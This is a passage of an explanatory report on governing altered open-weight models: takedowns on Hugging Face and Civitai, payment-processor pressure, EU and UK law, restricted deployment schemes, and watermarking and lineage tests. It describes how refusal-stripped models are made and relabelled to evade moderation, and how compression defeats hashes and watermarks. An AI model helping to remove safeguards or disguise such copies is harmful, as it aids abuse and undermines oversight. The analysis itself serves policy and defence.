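Licences work better against companies that have something to lose. In July 2025 Stability AI added a ban on sexually explicit images to its usage policy. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its online image generator the day before the ban took effect. Civitai complied after looking until the last moment for ways to limit the disruption. People who already had Stable Diffusion on their own computers could keep using it as before.

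### What hosting sites take down

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material designed to gain unauthorised access to computers and material that attempts to generate malicious code. An altered model can write malicious code without being designed to, so the company has to decide which models the policy covers.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another version, modified to remove refusals, under nearly the same name but without the words about hacking. Users had to accept some conditions before downloading this version, which the maker said refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. The maker also advertised an unrestricted Kimi K3.1, and other makers still openly offered models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed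 one model and left the others.

If a site judges models by their descriptions, a maker can get around it by writing a blander description. The people who moved banned models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face did this systematically. 404 Media reports that they used names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity would find nothing. Users could find the right file through a separate website, where they could look up a model by its old name, its old address or its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that identifies the file.

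Hugging Face has also missed models that nobody tried to hide. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models with explicit file names for making pornographic images of female celebrities, although the site's policy forbids sexual content made without consent. The site held more than three million models by September 2026, and it relies heavily on users to report violations.

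That month Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder". Nvidia can afford far more moderation than Hugging Face could, and as a large public company it has more to lose from a scandal. But it also sells the processors on which people run these models, so it has a commercial interest in a busy, open site. The many altered models that Stokel-Walker found in November do not suggest that the site's policy has become stricter yet.

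### Does it help that a few accounts do most of the copying?

10a Labs argues that removing producers achieves little, because there are more than a thousand of them and others have usually already copied their models. It says supply is most concentrated at the redistribution stage, where three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies.

If Hugging Face deleted all three accounts, 3,959 compressed copies from other accounts would remain by 10a Labs' count, more than the 3,471 originals. Deleting the busiest account would mostly remove altered models, which make up four-fifths of its output, but deleting the student's account would remove more than 25,000 other conversions along with 364 altered ones. Others could also take over the work, because compressing a model takes far less skill than altering one did before the one-command tool.

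One of the three accounts, responsible for 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. The researchers don't say who removed it. They write that the account's copies persist elsewhere but don't say how many, so this case cannot show how much removing an account reduces supply.

Many application builders get their models from sources other than Hugging Face. While 43 per cent of applications mention a popular installation program that has its own library of models, only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Removing a model from that library might therefore inconvenience more builders than removing it from Hugging Face. NPR reports that the programmer behind the one-command tool is working to keep the tool available in case sites take down altered models.

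There is better evidence for image models. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 models from eight sites, all advertised for something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. Three-quarters of the models in this broad category were for sexual or nude images, and more than a third infringed intellectual property, for example by copying a cartoon character. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the models, and about 12 per cent of its labels in a checked sample were wrong.

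About 41 per cent of the models were copies that one site had taken from another. A single archive site, which publishes no content policy, listed 8,318 of them. Of these, 997 had disappeared from Civitai, where they came from, but people could still download them through the archive.

However, that archive depends on other companies for storage. It keeps many of its files on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to just 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the folders holding these files had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard for users to recognise and report. Hugging Face could still find them by comparing hashes, and Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share the hashes of models they have banned. The archivists' index shows that hashes can find exact copies. But changing a single number in a file changes its hash, so anyone who compresses or slightly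 retrains the model can defeat the comparison.

Some makers of image models use moderation to protect their work. Wang and colleagues found twelve models whose descriptions contained a long, incoherent string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases. If someone copies one of these models and its description to a heavily moderated site, the site may remove the copy because of the phrases.

### Pressure from payment companies

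Civitai tightened its rules in 2025 because it was about to lose the ability to take card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reports that in April the site first banned self-harm content and several kinds of sexual content, and made images of real people harder to find. This didn't satisfy its card processor. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model based on a real person, however innocent, and said that "specialist payment partners" required this within the week. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments were due to stop the next day.

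404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July under pressure from payment companies. Civitai later regained ordinary card payments through a separate, more restricted site and said its moderation had persuaded the payment companies.

Like the Ivorian electricity company, the payment companies could see what their customer was doing and withhold something it needed every day. They have no such leverage over a volunteer who shares files and sells nothing.

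Wang and colleagues found a surge of copies on the archive site on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first change. New uploads to Civitai of the kinds of model they studied hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. That comparison is weak evidence of the effect of the ban on real people, because the ban came only in late May and affected a small part of their collection.

Civitai's ban on models of real people probably reduced what people could easily find. 404 Media reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models and that volunteers had moved about 5,000 to Hugging Face by July. An earlier survey, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), counted 33,804 on Civitai. The volunteers had therefore saved between a tenth and a seventh of them, depending on the total used. More may have followed, and volunteers presumably saved the most popular models first, so use probably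 fell less than the number of models did. Still, a woman with a few thousand followers may be better protected than a film star, because fewer strangers would bother to save a model of her.

Payment companies are also not accountable to anyone for what they choose to prohibit. Civitai's ban covered ordinary pictures and satire as well as pornography. Two of the banned models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to satirise.

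### What the law requires of people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the companies that develop them and put them on the European market. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties if their weights are public and their licence lets people use, change and redistribute them.

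The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission fine providers from August 2026.

People who modify a model can become providers themselves. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed a rule of thumb. A modifier counts as a provider if

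C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

where C is the computing power used in training. *Deep Ignorance* shows how far this is from the cost of undoing a safeguard. Its models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so a modifier would have to train one on about 183 billion more to cross the line. The longest attack in that study used 305 million, about 600 times fewer. Removing refusals usually takes much less than that, and someone who edits them directly out of the weights hardly trains the model at all. Compressing and re-uploading a model doesn't involve training it either.

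A lower threshold would cover many companies that fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and it might not stop those with harmful ones. For most models, a modifier who became a provider would have to document the change, but those duties don't forbid removing refusals. The Act can do more by requiring the developer of a very large model to consider before release what altered copies could do.

Britain has gone further with image models by banning certain tools because of their purpose. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a small add-on that took 15 minutes to train as well as a complete model. It also covers a private copy on somebody's computer, which neither a hosting site nor a payment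 company can control.

The government later amended the bill to let authorised testers, including AI developers and child protection groups, check whether models can produce such images. Testing had been legally risky because creating the images is a crime.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In January 2026 the government said it would also use the Crime and Policing Bill to ban tools designed for making such images.

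A law based on purpose is easier to apply when a model has only one use. A court can tell the purpose of an add-on that undresses people in photographs, but a single altered text model might write horror stories, test a company's security or help with a scam. Lawmakers who wanted to ban altered text models would face the same problem Hugging Face has with its content policy. Enforcement also depends on finding the person responsible, who may live in a country without such a law. Criminal penalties are more likely to deter a company that sells access to altered models, or a hobbyist who uses a real name, than somebody already planning a serious crime.

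### Keeping part of the model out of users' hands

A developer could avoid some of these problems by not giving users everything they need to run the model on their own. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways of doing this. They don't consider any of the three an open-weight release in the usual sense, but suggest them as possible steps before one.

**Split deployment** divides the model's layers between the user's computer and the developer's server. The user's computer runs the first layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, which runs the private layers and sends back its results. The user's computer may then finish the calculation. The developer can refuse service to a banned user, limit how much anyone uses the model, or shut the server down.

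A language model has to repeat this exchange for every word fragment it writes. If each exchange adds a twentieth of a second, an answer of 1,000 fragments takes 50 seconds longer. A hospital would also have to send activations calculated from its patients' records to the developer, and these activations may reveal some of what the records contain.

A determined user would try to replace the missing layers, perhaps by training substitutes on recordings of the server's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model, but that nobody knows how the effort required grows with larger portions or larger models. Hiding more layers should make reconstruction harder, but it also leaves the user with less of the model. If one person succeeds, everyone else can download the substitute layers and stop using the server.

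**Hardware locking** ties a model to secure chips. In one version, the developer publishes the weights in encrypted form, and only approved chips hold the key. These chips decrypt the weights internally and never release them. Users would need special hardware, which many smaller organisations could not afford, and someone would have to keep certifying chips and models as they changed.

The secrets stored in the Xbox One's chip stayed protected for years, but a breach would matter more for an AI model, because weights extracted from a single chip would run on any sufficiently powerful computer. To prevent that, ordinary computers would also have to refuse to run uncertified models. Whoever issued the certificates could then block any modified model, including a hospital's own.

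**Encrypted inference** uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. In a toy version, the owner multiplies every number by a secret 7, so 3 and 5 become 21 and 35. A stranger can add these to get 56 without knowing the secret, and the owner then divides by 7 to get the answer, 8. Real schemes are far harder to crack and also support multiplication, but they make each calculation much slower.

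The developer would publish encrypted weights, and only the developer could encrypt users' requests to the model. The user's computer would do most of the computation, but the developer could refuse to encrypt a request. The developer would also have to control the decryption of answers, because with a single key, anyone able to decrypt the answers could also decrypt the weights. Casper and colleagues report that current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which makes it thousands of times larger.

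All three methods make users depend on the developer or a chip maker, so a hospital, for example, could no longer count on the model staying available and unchanged. They also make it difficult or impossible to adapt the whole model, which is the main reason many people want its weights. If used as a trial, they would let the developer watch how people use the model while it could still decide against full release. But the developer could get much the same information more simply by offering the complete model through its own servers.

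Some models are already too large for some users to run on their own hardware. KIberblick, a German news site, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, far more than a home graphics card can hold. People who cannot afford such a machine have to rent one or use a hosting company, which can apply its own filters. Wang and colleagues found that two such companies offered 3,930 of the image models in their collection, so hosts don't always want to filter. They may filter more if payment card companies or lawmakers pressure them too.

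### Tracing altered copies

Even if nobody can stop a model from spreading, a watermark may help show where a copy came from. A watermark is an identifying mark that a developer puts in a model. Some watermarks slightly change how the program chooses each word, so users can switch them off by running different software. More durable ones are in the weights themselves, either as an unusual response to a secret prompt or as a faint pattern of noise spread across the numbers.

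Casper and colleagues cite tests in which compressing a model, fine-tuning it, merging it with another or removing parts of it made the watermarks in its text undetectable. People who share altered models routinely make several of these changes, so they could erase a watermark without knowing it was there. Some watermarks in the weights survive more of these changes, but a new model trained on the old one's answers may not carry them.

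Lineage tests, which need no mark, compare the weights of two models to estimate whether they were trained independently. They work because a fine-tuned model's weights normally stay close to its parent's. A hosting site could use such a test to recognise a descendant of GLM-5.3 even if the uploader called it "Test model", and a developer could use one to show that somebody had broken its licence.

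Comparing two models takes little computation, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a site as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new uploads every day. A site could reduce the work by checking new uploads only against a short list of dangerous models. The tests are also less reliable for models merged from several parents, models trained on another model's answers, and models whose origin someone has deliberately disguised.

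A related technique, proof of training, would let a developer prove cryptographically that it had left certain documents out of a model's training data. Outsiders could then check filtering claims that they now have to trust. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters still takes far too much computing power.

A lineage test can identify a model's parent but cannot show whether anyone has removed the model's refusals, so the site would also have to test its behaviour. If a lineage test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of three million unrelated models, that would be 30,000 false matches, so people would need to check the results before the site removed anything.
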